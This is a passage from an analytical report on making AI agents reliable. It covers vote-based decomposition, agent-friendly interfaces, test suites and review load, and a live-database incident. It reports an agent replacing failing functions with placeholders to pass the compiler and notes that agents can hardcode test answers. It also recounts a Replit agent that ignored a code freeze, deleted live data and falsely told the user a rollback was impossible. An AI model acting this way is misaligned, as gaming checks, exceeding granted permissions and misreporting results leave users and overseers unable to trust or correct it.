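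These tests involve knowledge and judgement, while MAKER's errors were mostly slips in following clear instructions, so rewording might work better for MAKER. Assuming from the start that errors are independent still seems unsafe. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), which proposes a similar scheme of small steps and voting for businesses, assumes that calls with different random seeds fail independently.

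A firm could test the assumption by running each test question twice, provided it knows the right answers. It could then estimate the average accuracy and how often two calls on the same question both succeed. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) uses these two figures to derive limits on how much voting can add.

### Who splits the task

MAKER executed a plan that the researchers had written. They wrote it themselves to separate execution from insight, by which they mean working out what to do. Cognizant likewise describes MAKER as focused on "flawless execution of a known plan".

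Voting cannot check the plan. With 19 disks, the same two rules would carry the whole stack to the middle peg instead of the third, even if every vote were right about the next move. MAKER removes random slips, because other votes correct them, but it moves the difficulty of splitting the task to the designer. Errors that the model repeats remain, and they are harder to notice because the votes agree.

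The puzzle is also unusually easy to split. Each call receives the complete state of the problem, and each move has exactly one right answer, which MAKER can compare character by character. *Curriculum Guided Massive Multi Agent System Solving For Robust Long Horizon Tasks* (2025) used the same puzzle but accepted any legal sequence of moves. Under that rule, two correct calls can disagree, which would split the vote. The problem is greater for customer replies, because good answers differ in wording and the system needs a way to judge which ones mean the same thing.

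Missing information is even harder to handle. Three of the models that Ritchie and colleagues tested missed a brand because the database spelled its name without a space. Even if the search had been a separate step with a vote on its result, the votes would probably all have gone to the same wrong answer.

The researchers acknowledge much of this. They leave open whether some important problems can't be split into simple enough steps, or would take too much computation to split. They also ran a small test in which models did the splitting. Some model calls proposed ways to divide a multiplication problem into two simpler ones, others voted on the proposals, and others solved the pieces and combined them. With enough votes, the system solved every five-digit multiplication in the test and about 95% of the six-digit ones. But schools teach a well-known way to split up long multiplication, so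 the test provides little evidence about problems without one.

*Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example* (2026) comes closer to that case. The task is to write a program from examples of its inputs and outputs, without being told how to break the problem up. The researchers trained a model to propose subgoals suited to the solver, the program that has to carry them out. This method solved 42.3% of a set of tasks from an outside source, compared with 33.0% for a version trained without regard to the solver. The advantage disappeared on a set where the order of the steps was already fixed. A good split seems to depend on what the solver can do, so a designer may have to redo it when the model changes, much as teams had to rewrite their prompts after upgrades.

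Other work also supports splitting tasks when possible. *LEAD* (2026) compared two ways of helping models through long puzzles, shortening the text they had to read and isolating each reasoning step, and found that isolation accounted for most of the gain in reliability. Khanal calls decomposition the most effective intervention for long agent tasks. Khanal also found that giving agents a memory of earlier episodes never improved their reliability on long tasks and made six of the ten models perform worse.

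Khanal's estimate of the gain looks too generous, though, because all the short pieces still have to succeed. The estimate is that a long task's success rate rises towards a short task's if the agent starts afresh at each boundary. One model in the study, GLM-4.5 Air, completed 94.9% of short tasks and 66.7% of very long ones. Eight independent pieces at 94.9% would all succeed only about 66% of the time, which is no better than its rate on very long tasks. The gain has to come from checking each piece before starting the next, as MAKER's voting does.

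The researchers also see a safety benefit in extreme decomposition. Each call receives little information and can affect little, so people can audit and isolate it more easily, and small models can do most of the work. But a model given only one move cannot detect that the whole task is harmful or has gone wrong. MAKER's result also casts doubt on the idea that models are safer while they cannot sustain long tasks, because a small model from 2025 carried out a million steps once people had supplied the plan and the surrounding software.

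## Interfaces built for agents instead of people

Each model call in MAKER received the whole state of the puzzle as a few lines of text and returned a move in a fixed format. Most office software lacks such a simple interface and shows its state on a screen, so an agent has to work out what is there and then click and type as a person would.

### Why screens are hard for agents

An agent cancelling a hotel booking on a website receives a screenshot, finds the booking in a list, estimates the coordinates of a small menu button and clicks. Then it takes another screenshot and continues through a cancellation form and a confirmation page. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) notes that an agent can pick the right element and still fail because it estimates the position slightly wrong. If the cancellation takes 15 actions and each one succeeds 99% of the time, the agent finishes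 about 86% of the time.

Some errors also produce no message. A click that lands just beside the button changes nothing, and a filter the agent set ten steps ago may still be hiding half the bookings. An agent that doesn't check will carry on as if the last step had worked.

The hotel could instead offer an application programming interface (API), a set of requests that other programs can send to its system. The agent would send one request with the booking number and the word "cancel". The system would reply with a confirmation, or with an error if the booking does not exist. The agent would then have to get one action right instead of 15, and a failed request would be obvious. An agent that sends the wrong booking number could still cancel the wrong booking.

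### SWE-agent and the plain command line

Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) argued in *SWE-agent* that language models are a new kind of software user and need their own interfaces. Their agent fixed bugs in open-source Python projects. The Linux shell, the text command line that programmers use, was the obvious interface, but it made editing awkward. To change a few lines, the agent had to rewrite the whole file or use a terse text-substitution command. Neither method showed the result, so the agent could miss a bad edit.

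The researchers wrote a small set of commands to replace these methods. One shows 100 numbered lines of a file at a time. Another replaces a range of lines and immediately displays the new version. The search commands list at most 50 results, with a message to narrow the search if there are more. A linter, a program that checks code for basic mistakes such as wrong indentation, examines every edit. If it finds a serious error, SWE-agent discards the edit, shows the agent the error and prompts it to try again.

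The researchers tested these choices with GPT-4 Turbo on 300 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports in which a fix counts only if the project's tests pass.

| Interface | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| SWE-agent, complete | 18.0% |
| Without the linter | 15.0% |
| Without the search commands | 15.7% |
| Search results shown one at a time | 12.0% |
| Whole file shown instead of 100 lines | 12.7% |
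| Without the edit command | 10.3% |
| Plain shell | 11.0% |

The agent solved 54 tasks with the complete interface and 33 with the plain shell. Yang and colleagues also report a larger gap of 10.7 percentage points, but it compares SWE-agent with a worked example in its prompt against a shell agent without one. When neither had an example, SWE-agent scored 16.3% and the shell agent 7.3%.

Most of the gain seems to come from the edit command, since without it the agent did no better than with the plain shell. Some of the smaller gaps may be chance, as the difference between 18.0% and 15.7% is only seven tasks. The one-at-a-time search is still a useful warning about copying interfaces built for people. It showed results the way code editors do, and the agent often went through every match until it ran out of budget, doing worse than with no search command at all.

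The linter prevents some bad edits, which matters because one bad edit made the next more likely. An attempt to edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but only 57.2% once one edit had failed. The p^n formula assumes independent steps, so it is too optimistic here. The linter removes many syntax errors rather than moving or hiding them. It cannot catch a well-formed edit that fixes the wrong thing, and about half of the unsolved tasks ended with an incorrect or overly specific fix.

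Members of the same team later released *mini-swe-agent*, a far simpler agent of about 100 lines of code whose only tool is the shell. According to its PyPI page, it scores over 74% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks checked by people, and better models have made much of the special tooling of 2024 unnecessary. The jump from 18% to 74% can't show how much the interface matters today, since the tasks and the models both changed. The bug reports are also public, so newer models may have seen some of the fixes in training.

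In *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, Yu and Desell (2026) kept each agent's model fixed and varied its tools. They ran the coding agents Claude Code (with Claude Sonnet 4.6) and Codex (with GPT-5.5) on 100 SWE-bench tasks and 93 computation tasks of their own. Each agent worked with its normal tools, with a shell but no editing tools, and with a single tool that runs code. Pass rates differed by less than three percentage points between the tool sets, and none of the main differences was statistically significant, though with about 100 tasks in each group the study could have missed a small difference. Compared with the cheaper of the other two tool sets, the single tool cut Claude's cost on the computation tasks by about 25% and Codex's on SWE-bench by about 20%. It may have raised Claude's cost on SWE-bench by 14%, though that could be chance.

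The 2024 result may still hold for weaker models. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four models, three of them different sizes of the same family. Ready-made tools for reading, searching and editing files improved the results of models that used the shell badly, while models that used it well worked effectively with the shell alone and cost much less. A running task list also helped weaker models solve more tasks, but for stronger ones it mainly saved money. The ready-made tools included checks, such as refusing to edit a file the agent had not read, so the study compared whole interfaces and not just the number of tools. Firms that run small, cheap models may therefore need interfaces that firms with the best models can do without.

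### Agents on websites

*Beyond Browsing* (2024) compared three agents on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on working websites. One agent clicked through the pages, one called the sites' APIs, and a hybrid could do both. The API agent beat the browsing agent on most sites, and the hybrid beat both on all of them. *Internal APIs Are All You Need* (2026) reports that the hybrid beat browsing alone by more than 24%.

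The hybrid agent used browsing alone in 14.3% of tasks and solved 25.0% of those. It used APIs alone in 8.0% and solved 40.0%, and combined the two in the remaining 77.7% and solved 42.0%. These rates are not a fair comparison of the methods, because the agent chose its method for each task and may have browsed where no suitable API existed. Even with access to both methods, it solved only about 39% of all tasks, so good access did not make the agents of 2024 dependable.

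Screen-operating agents have improved a great deal since then. *cua-speedrun* (2026) notes that several recent models have reported above-human scores on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of short desktop tasks, although earlier work found that agents took longer than people. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) replaced those tasks with 108 much longer ones, which take agents more than 250 steps on average, compared with fewer than 30 before. The median task takes a person about 1.6 hours.

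OSWorld 2.0 has two scores that are easy to confuse. As *RSIAgent* (2026) defines them, the partial score is the average of task scores that run from 0 to 1, while the binary score is the share of tasks that earn a full 1. *Qwen-CUA* (2026), published in August, reports both for two models:

| Model | Fully completed | Partial score | Average steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-CUA | 18.5% | 48.4% | 219 |
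| Qwen-CUA-Max | 21.2% | 53.3% | 207 |

These are one developer's own results, and other models may do better. Some researchers use an 82-task subset that runs offline, so their scores are not directly comparable with scores on all 108 tasks.

Fully completed tasks contribute 21.2 points of the stronger model's 53.3% partial score, and the other tasks earned about 41% credit on average, so the score does not mean that the model nearly finishes half its tasks. The usefulness of this partial work depends on who takes over. A person supervising the agent may be glad of a half-completed expense claim, but if nobody is watching, someone later has to find out which receipts the agent entered.

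The formula from the start of the report also helps explain why agents do so well on the older benchmark and so badly on this one. A 21.2% success rate over 207 steps corresponds to about 99.25% accuracy per step, which would complete a 30-step task about 80% of the time. This is a rough estimate, because errors are not independent and agents recover from some of them. According to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, failures on OSWorld 2.0 include losing track of constraints, missing hidden state and not verifying the result. Replacing 40 clicks with one API request would make these runs much shorter, but it wouldn't stop an agent that had forgotten a budget limit from overspending.

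### MCP and WebMCP

*Build the web for agents, not agents for the web* (2025) argues that neither web pages nor APIs suit agents, because web pages are designed for people and APIs for software developers. It calls on researchers to design "Agentic Web Interfaces" for agents. *Building the Web for Agents* (2025) presents one such design, VOIX, in which a site declares the actions it offers so that agents don't have to infer them from the page.

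The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is already in wide use. It is a common format for services to list their tools and for agents to call them, so a company can build one connection that works with many agents. Anthropic released it as open source in November 2024 (McCaffrey, 2026, *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure*). In July 2026, the protocol's maintainers reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main developer kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026, release announcement). Downloads include repeated automatic installations, so they don't show how many services offer tools or how well the tools work.

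Before the July version, servers stored information about each session that the agent's model could not see. Now each request is self-contained. If a job takes several requests, the service can issue a reference, such as a basket number, which the model passes back each time. The maintainers found that this works better than state hidden in the connection, because the model can see the reference and use it across tools.

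A tool can also now reply that it needs more information or a confirmation, and the agent's software resends the request with the user's answer. The database company Supabase wants to use this to ask users for confirmation before a query deletes data. This check works only if the user reads the question.

WebMCP applies a similar idea inside the browser. A website registers JavaScript functions or ordinary forms as tools, and an agent in the browser can call them instead of reading the page (InfoQ, *WebMCP Standard Proposal for Agentic Web Actuation Now Available in Chrome*, 2026). WebMCP is much less settled than MCP. Chrome for Developers (2026) opened a public trial with Chrome 149, and Chromium's *Intent to Experiment* gives version 157 as the estimated release. Agents can use WebMCP only on a page open in a tab or similar window (The DropTimes, *Google Details WebMCP Origin Trial for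 Chrome 149 With DevTools Support*).

Other browsers have been slower to adopt WebMCP. *WebMCP in 2026* (Tiwari, 2026) reported in late August that Microsoft's Edge kept the feature behind a setting and that Firefox and Safari had made no commitment. WebMCP is a community draft, not an official web standard. Minutes from the W3C (2026), which maintains web standards, show that its architecture reviewers had not delivered their opinion by 20 August. Early adopters have already had to update their code because Chrome 150 deprecated the original name of the main call.

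### Whether better models make the aids unnecessary

These aids may be temporary for two different reasons. *From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (2026) calls interfaces like SWE-agent's "transitional mechanisms" because it proposes that developers rebuild the underlying software for machines. The more common argument is that models will improve until they no longer need the aids.

The best-known example of the second argument is Vercel's *We removed 80% of our agent's tools*, from December 2025. Vercel, a web hosting company, had an internal agent called d0 that turned employees' questions into database queries. Its engineers had given d0 17 tools, including ones for finding tables, planning queries and checking syntax. They replaced these with one tool that runs shell commands and one that runs database queries, and let the model, Claude Opus 4.5, read the files that describe the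 company's data.

The new agent answered all five test questions correctly, and the old one answered four. This is weak evidence of a higher success rate, since an agent that is right 80% of the time would get all five right about a third of the time. The evidence that the new agent is more efficient is stronger. Average time fell from 275 to 77 seconds. Part of that drop came from the question the old agent failed, which took it 724 seconds, but the average for the other four also fell, from about 163 seconds to about 62. Token use fell by 37%.

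Vercel adds that this "only worked" because its data files were already well organised, with consistent names and clear definitions. In that sense, its documentation, rather than its tools, was the agent-friendly interface. Well-organised repositories help coding agents in a similar way. *Testing if "bash is all you need"*, a later test by Vercel and the evaluation company Braintrust, concluded that a database query language was still the most direct way to work with structured data, while the shell was useful for exploring and checking. The testers also had to correct five expected answers that were wrong or ambiguous, and errors on that scale could easily decide the result of a test with five questions.

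Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that harnesses encode assumptions about what a model can't do, and that these assumptions can become outdated. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, tended to finish tasks too early as it neared the limit of text it could process at once, so Anthropic's engineers added resets that cleared this text. InfoQ (2026) reports that a structured handover allowed the next agent to continue. When the engineers ran the same harness on Claude Opus 4.5, they found that the assumption behind the resets was out of date. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) treats deciding what to remove as part of designing a harness.

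However, Anthropic says that the range of interesting harness designs moves instead of shrinking as models improve, according to a March 2026 post quoted in *Harness Design Moves, Not Shrinks* (Bob, 2026). Pan and colleagues' interviews suggest a practical reason to remove old harness parts promptly, since a newer model can break a workflow built around an older model's behavior.

Much of this dispute comes from treating aids and limits as the same thing. Aids such as file viewers and planning tools make up for things a model does badly, so they lose their value once the model does those things well. Limits on what an agent can do protect against the failures that remain, and even a much better model can still fail in rare cases. Vercel deleted most of d0's tools, but it describes the agent as working through a read-only view of the company's data warehouse. Fan and colleagues likewise kept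 a permission check and a ban on accessing files outside the project in every version they tested.

These experiments also provide little evidence about graphical interfaces, because none of them replaced the shell with a screen and mouse. The shell is itself a text interface that takes precise commands and usually reports errors, and programs could easily use it long before language models existed. Agents that dropped special tools in favour of the shell moved from one machine-readable interface to another.

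### Who pays, and what happens to the sites that nobody rebuilds

Service owners do most of the work of providing a new interface, while much of the benefit goes to agents' developers and users. The MCP maintainers report that implementers spend most of their integration time on authorisation, the rules about who may do what. The July version will also mean extra work for some implementers, especially those whose services relied on sessions, although features that the maintainers retire will keep working for at least a year. An online shop may recover the expense if agents bring it orders, but a news site funded by advertising has less reason to let agents skip its pages.

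A separate interface for agents can prevent missed clicks, but the site also has to keep it consistent with the one for people. Suppose a hotel adds a notice to its booking page that a cheap rate is non-refundable, but forgets to add it to the tool that agents use. An agent could then book the room without warning its user, who would lose the money if they cancelled.

Agents are likely to fall back on the screen for sites and systems that never get an agent interface. *Beyond Browsing* treats browsing as the backup where APIs are missing or incomplete, so agents will probably be least reliable there. Small businesses and old internal systems seem especially likely to lack such an interface.

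*Internal APIs Are All You Need* proposes that agents discover the unpublished APIs that many web pages use to get data from their site's servers, and share what they find. This might give agents much of the benefit of an interface built for them without any work by the site's owner. But the owner has made no promise to keep an unpublished API stable, so an update could break the agents that depend on it without warning. An agent that calls the API directly could also bypass a warning or check that exists only on the page, and the owner or a customer would then suffer the consequences of the error.

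If a firm tests its agent only on services with good interfaces, it won't discover the agent's failures on other services until a customer sends the agent to one.

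## Codebases reorganised so that tests catch agents' errors

A better interface reduces an agent's mistakes, but something still has to catch the rest. Software engineers have an advantage here because a computer can run code and check the result. An automatic check that tells right results from wrong ones is called a verifier, and most software projects had verifiers long before AI agents arrived.

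### The loop and its weak point

Suppose an online shop charges the wrong price when a customer enters two 10% discount codes. A developer writes a test that passes only if a $100 order with both codes costs $81. The agent reads the code and writes a change. It runs the compiler, which turns code into a working program and rejects code that breaks the language's rules. The agent fixes whatever the compiler rejects, then runs the tests. The new test fails with the message "expected 81, received 80". The agent sees that it added the two discounts together instead of applying one after the other, corrects this and runs everything again. It stops when all the tests pass, including the old ones, or when it runs out of budget.

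Retrying is cheap because the agent works on a copy of the code, so a mediocre agent can eventually finish most tasks this way. But the tests then decide how good the finished work is. Let p be the chance that an attempt is right and f the chance that the tests accept a wrong one. If attempts are independent and the tests accept every right attempt, the share of accepted changes that are wrong is

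(1 − p)f / (p + (1 − p)f)

| Chance that an attempt is right | Tests accept 1% of wrong attempts | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.2% | 2% | 11% |
| 50% | 1% | 9% | 33% |
| 20% | 4% | 29% | 67% |

Only a better agent or better tests can make accepted work more likely to be right. Extra attempts, which do not appear in the formula, only help the agent get something accepted. An agent that reads the error messages can also raise f by fitting its change to the test, for example by returning 81 whenever an order costs $100.

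### A repository built for Codex

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how a small team at OpenAI built a product under the rule that people would write none of the code. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote everything, including the tests. Five months after work began in late August 2025, the repository held about a million lines, and the team had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests (proposed code changes). The team grew from three engineers to seven in that time, and hundreds of OpenAI employees used the product. Lopopolo estimates that the work took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand, though nobody built a second version to compare.

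Progress was slow at first, and he blames the environment. When Codex failed, the engineers asked what it was missing and had Codex add that to the repository. They rarely just told it to try again.

Much of what Codex lacked was information, such as decisions that engineers had made in chat threads it could not see. The team therefore moved design documents, product specifications, plans and records of decisions into a folder beside the code. They first tried one very long instruction file, but it left less room in Codex's context for the task, quickly went out of date, and was hard to check automatically. They replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that points to the other documents. Automatic checks now verify the links between documents, and an agent regularly looks for documents that no longer match the code.

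The team also let Codex start its own copy of the application for each change, operate it through a browser, take screenshots and search the logs. If an engineer asks for a service that starts in under 800 milliseconds, Codex can therefore measure whether it does.

Code in each area of the product belongs to one of six layers, and each layer may depend on others in only one direction. Linters and structural tests enforce these constraints, along with rules on naming, logging and file size. The team included instructions in the linters' error messages for how the agent should fix the problem. When written guidance didn't work, the engineers turned it into an automated check.

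People still set priorities, turned users' complaints into acceptance criteria and judged the results. They could review pull requests but did not have to, and other agents did almost all the reviewing. The volume of code may explain why. The million lines were spread over 1,500 pull requests, an average of more than 600 lines each. Each engineer was responsible for 3.5 pull requests a day, or about 2,300 lines, which is more than most people could read closely.

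The rules prevent the errors they describe, but Codex also copied poor patterns already in the code. At first, engineers spent every Friday, a fifth of their week, cleaning up problems the checks had missed. Background agents now do most of this, and people can approve most of the resulting fixes in under a minute. I worry more about how the team treats tests that fail only sometimes, because it often runs them again instead of holding up the change. If a real bug makes a test fail three times in ten, the second run will usually pass and the bug will go unnoticed.

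Lopopolo argues that, at this pace, fixing mistakes later takes little effort and waiting loses a lot of time. That is reasonable for an internal product, but less so for software that moves money, because the harm may be done before anyone fixes the code. He gives no defect rates, and says the team does not know how the design will hold up over years. *Harness Engineering*, a commentary on Martin Fowler's website, is more cautious, arguing that such systems should direct people's effort to where it matters most, not necessarily eliminate it.

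### Porting Bun with an existing test suite

OpenAI's team started with an empty repository, so it had no independent record of what the product should do. Bun's developers had one. Bun, which runs and builds JavaScript applications and has over 22 million downloads a month, was written in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory themselves, and it had recurring crashes and memory leaks. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many of those errors before the program runs.

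Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, reports that he moved all 535,496 lines of Bun to Rust in 11 days, using about 50 automated workflows in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. He created Bun and works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an unreleased Anthropic model. He therefore has a conflict of interest, though he also describes what went wrong in considerable detail.

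Rewrites usually go badly. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, a rewrite planned for nine months can take more than two years, partly because the old version keeps gaining features that the new one must copy.

The test suite made this rewrite feasible. Bun's developers had written it in TypeScript, a language that Bun runs, so the same tests could check both the Zig version and the Rust version. On one Linux system they made nearly 1.4 million individual checks. Sumner also asked for a line-by-line translation with as few changes in behaviour as possible, so nearly every question about what the new program should do could be answered from the old one.

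He first spent about three hours working out with Claude how Zig patterns should map to Rust, and saved the result as a guide. Other agents worked out how long each piece of data needed to stay in memory. After a trial on three files, the workflows translated all 1,448. One agent wrote each file, two others looked for faults and a fourth made the corrections. At the peak, about 64 agents worked at once.

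None of the code worked at first. The compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which Sumner divided among the agents to fix. Once the program ran, he did the same with failing tests. Two days after the first full run on the project's test servers, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. He merged the port on 14 May 2026, when every test passed on all six platforms. The port cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, and he thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year.

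An agent can satisfy a verifier without doing the work. When Sumner asked for code that compiled, Claude replaced functions that had errors with empty placeholders, which the compiler accepted. Sumner stopped this by telling the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it. Before merging, he also checked that the tests were running, and he reports that none were skipped or deleted.

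The reviewing agents caught errors that the compiler could not. In one case, new code released a block of memory while another library was still using it. The code compiled, but a reviewer that saw only the change and was told to assume it was wrong found the error.

### Defects that got past Bun's tests

By July, Sumner knew of 19 defects that the port had introduced and the tests had missed, and the team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but does different things.

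In one case, a line of Zig added a file to a list and checked the result in the same step. The matching Rust statement runs only in debug builds, which developers use while testing. The released version therefore never added the file to the list, and for some projects pages stopped updating properly during development. In another case, the Zig code ignored a stray byte at the end of some text, but the Rust version crashed.

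A third defect came from a placeholder limit of 64 that an agent had set where the Zig code had used 2,048. This cut the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects had more than that.

The reviewing agents also missed these errors, perhaps for the same reason that the writing agents made them. Code that looks the same in both languages is easy to approve when the instructions are to check that the two versions match. Another reviewer using the same model would probably not have helped much.

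Nineteen defects in about a million new lines is a small number, but it includes only those people had noticed. Claude Code had been running on the new version since 17 June. The developer Simon Willison (2026) confirmed this independently by finding the names of 563 Rust source files inside Claude Code. But he noted on 19 July that the version number had not yet appeared in a release outside Bun's preview channel, which meant many Bun users had not tried the new version.

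After the merge, the team ran 11 rounds of automated security review and began fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see what breaks. About 100 billion fuzzing runs led to around 15 fixes, though some of those bugs may already have been in the Zig code. The compiler cannot fully check the roughly 4% of the Rust code inside blocks marked "unsafe".

The port did remove some older failures. Building the same project 2,000 times used 6,745 MB of memory in the last Zig version and 609 MB in the new one.

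Few firms could repeat this, because few have a test suite that defines correct behaviour in such detail. For a new feature, someone has to write the tests first. If an agent misunderstands the request and also writes the tests, they may contain the same mistake as the code, and the faulty code will pass.

### What maintainers reject

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measures how much a good set of tests can miss. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 changes by AI agents. The changes were attempts at tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and 265 had passed its tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

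Maintainers also disagree with each other, so METR had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. Because they accepted only 68% of these, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, which turns 34% into 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would not have merged about half of the agents' changes that passed the tests.

Some rejections were for style, such as wordy code or code that ignored the project's conventions. Others were for changes that broke something else or did not fix the reported problem, which shows that incorrect changes can pass the tests. The style problems matter too, because untidy code makes the next change harder, but no test of behaviour would catch them.

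The agents had one attempt each and, unlike human contributors, no chance to respond to comments. METR doesn't claim that they couldn't meet the maintainers' standards. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and current models may do better. METR found weak evidence that acceptance by maintainers was rising more slowly than test scores, but that evidence disappeared when it looked only at the leading models of each period.

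### Whether instruction files help

If agents fail to follow a project's conventions, developers can write the conventions down. They often do this in a file called AGENTS.md, which the agent reads before starting. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four combinations of agent and model on 300 SWE-bench tasks and 138 new tasks from 12 lesser-known projects. Each agent worked without a file and with an AI-generated one. On the new tasks, it also worked with the file the project's developers had written.

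Generated files made no significant difference to the success rate (down 0.5% on SWE-bench and 2% on the new tasks) and raised costs by 20% and 23%. Files written by developers raised the success rate by 2.4%, which could easily be chance, though they did significantly better than generated ones. The agents followed the instructions in the files, which led them to explore and test more. General descriptions of the repository did not help.

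A later experiment, *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026), compared ways of supplying these files to two agents. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide for teams that run such agents, lists the results of both studies as null or conflicting.

These findings fit OpenAI's experience fairly well, since Lopopolo's team also gave up on a long file and moved important rules into linters. But Gloaguen and colleagues measured success by whether tests passed, so a file that taught an agent a project's style could have prevented many of the rejections METR recorded without changing the pass rate. Gloaguen's team advises including only requirements that the agent could not find elsewhere in the project, and testing the file before relying on it.

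### The load on reviewers

When tests cannot judge a change, a person has to, and agents now produce many more changes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company did not limit spending on AI tools.

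| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

Output per developer rose by a factor of 2.09. Part of that rise would probably have happened anyway, and the researchers' more cautious estimate of the gain from AI is a factor of about 1.5. Pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 and the number of reviewers by 1.5, so the load on each reviewer doubled. Reviewers still approved about half of pull requests without comment, but the number of such approvals by a typical reviewer roughly doubled.

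Together, these figures imply that about nine times as many pull requests received no human review. Of every 100 pull requests before, 11 went unreviewed. Afterwards there were about 310 for every 100 before, and about 99 of them went unreviewed.

The share of pull requests that were merged and the share that reversed an earlier change both barely moved, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. He and colleagues warn against concluding much more than that. The merge rate is a weak measure of quality once the people and tools deciding what to merge have become more lenient. The share of reversals can stay flat because the total number of changes has grown, and a bug that nobody notices leads to no reversal.

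The researchers also found that pull requests that fixed bugs grew 2.6 times per developer, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. They could not tell whether developers were clearing old defects or repairing new ones from AI-written code, but they found that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the changes with no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes with signs of it. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, which suggests that a few heavy users of agents account for most of it. In a different set of projects, *On Autopilot?*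 (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person with AI help closed without explicit review.

### From more code to more software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. Developers who used every generation of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes). They worked on 50% more projects but published only 30% more releases, the packaged versions that users install.

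The researchers explain the drop with a model in which each stage of production combines AI's output with human effort. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between the two, a measure of how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. A simplified version with one stage and equal weights shows what this means. Let C be the amount of code and H the amount of human effort, both measured relative to their earlier levels:

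output = (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If the amount of code rises to 2.8 times its old level and human effort stays the same, output rises by 24%, and even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. Further gains depend almost entirely on the people who review, test and release the work.

Other explanations are possible. A release can contain more changes than before, so 30% more releases could mean more than 30% more improvement. The developer data also come mainly from public projects and leave out most software that firms build for internal use. But Demirer and colleagues found a similar pattern in four app marketplaces, where the number of new apps rose overall while their total use in the first three months did not. Either the extra apps were poor or people had not found them yet.

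This is the strongest case so far for errors that a good test can catch, because the agent finds and fixes them before anyone else sees them. Other errors reach reviewers, who have less time for each change, or go into use unnoticed. A company could estimate how many go unnoticed by checking a random sample of the changes that no person had commented on, as two of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed did with their agents' answers. The merge and reversal rates that He and colleagues tracked cannot replace this check.

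## A deleted database and the limits of human approval

The agents that built OpenAI's product and ported Bun worked on copies of the code, so tests could reject a bad change before it affected anyone. When an agent can write to a live database, its changes take effect immediately. In July 2025, an agent made by Replit, whose platform lets people build software by describing what they want, deleted a customer's live data during a freeze on changes that he had declared.

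### What happened at Replit

The customer was Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded SaaStr, a community for people in the business software industry. He had spent nine days and more than 100 hours building an app with the agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, according to The Stack.

Lemkin declared a "code and action freeze" because the agent had repeatedly made changes he had not asked for. Bytebase's *How to Prevent an AI Agent From Dropping Your Production Database* quotes the standing directive as "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission", and SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. Tom's Hardware reports that on the ninth day, Lemkin discovered that the agent had deleted the database. It held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies. According to SaaStr, the agent ran destructive commands after its queries came back empty.

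Fortune (2025) quotes messages in which the agent called the deletion a catastrophic failure and attributed it to panic. Those messages are poor evidence of the cause, because a language model will produce a plausible explanation whenever someone asks for one.

The freeze failed because it was only a written instruction, and the agent still had working access to the database. Lemkin had not realised that Replit at the time gave each app a single database for both development and live use. A command that would have been harmless on test data therefore ran on the real records. Lemkin looked for a way to enforce the freeze but could not find one. The AI Incident Database quotes him as saying that the agent broke the freeze again seconds after he had complained about it in public.

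The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. The Stack notes that Replit's introductory documentation described a rollback that also reversed database changes, while SaaStr says the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation. Fortune reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually, whereas Bytebase, which makes database tools, says Replit's restore function worked. A customer who believed the agent might not have tried to recover the data.

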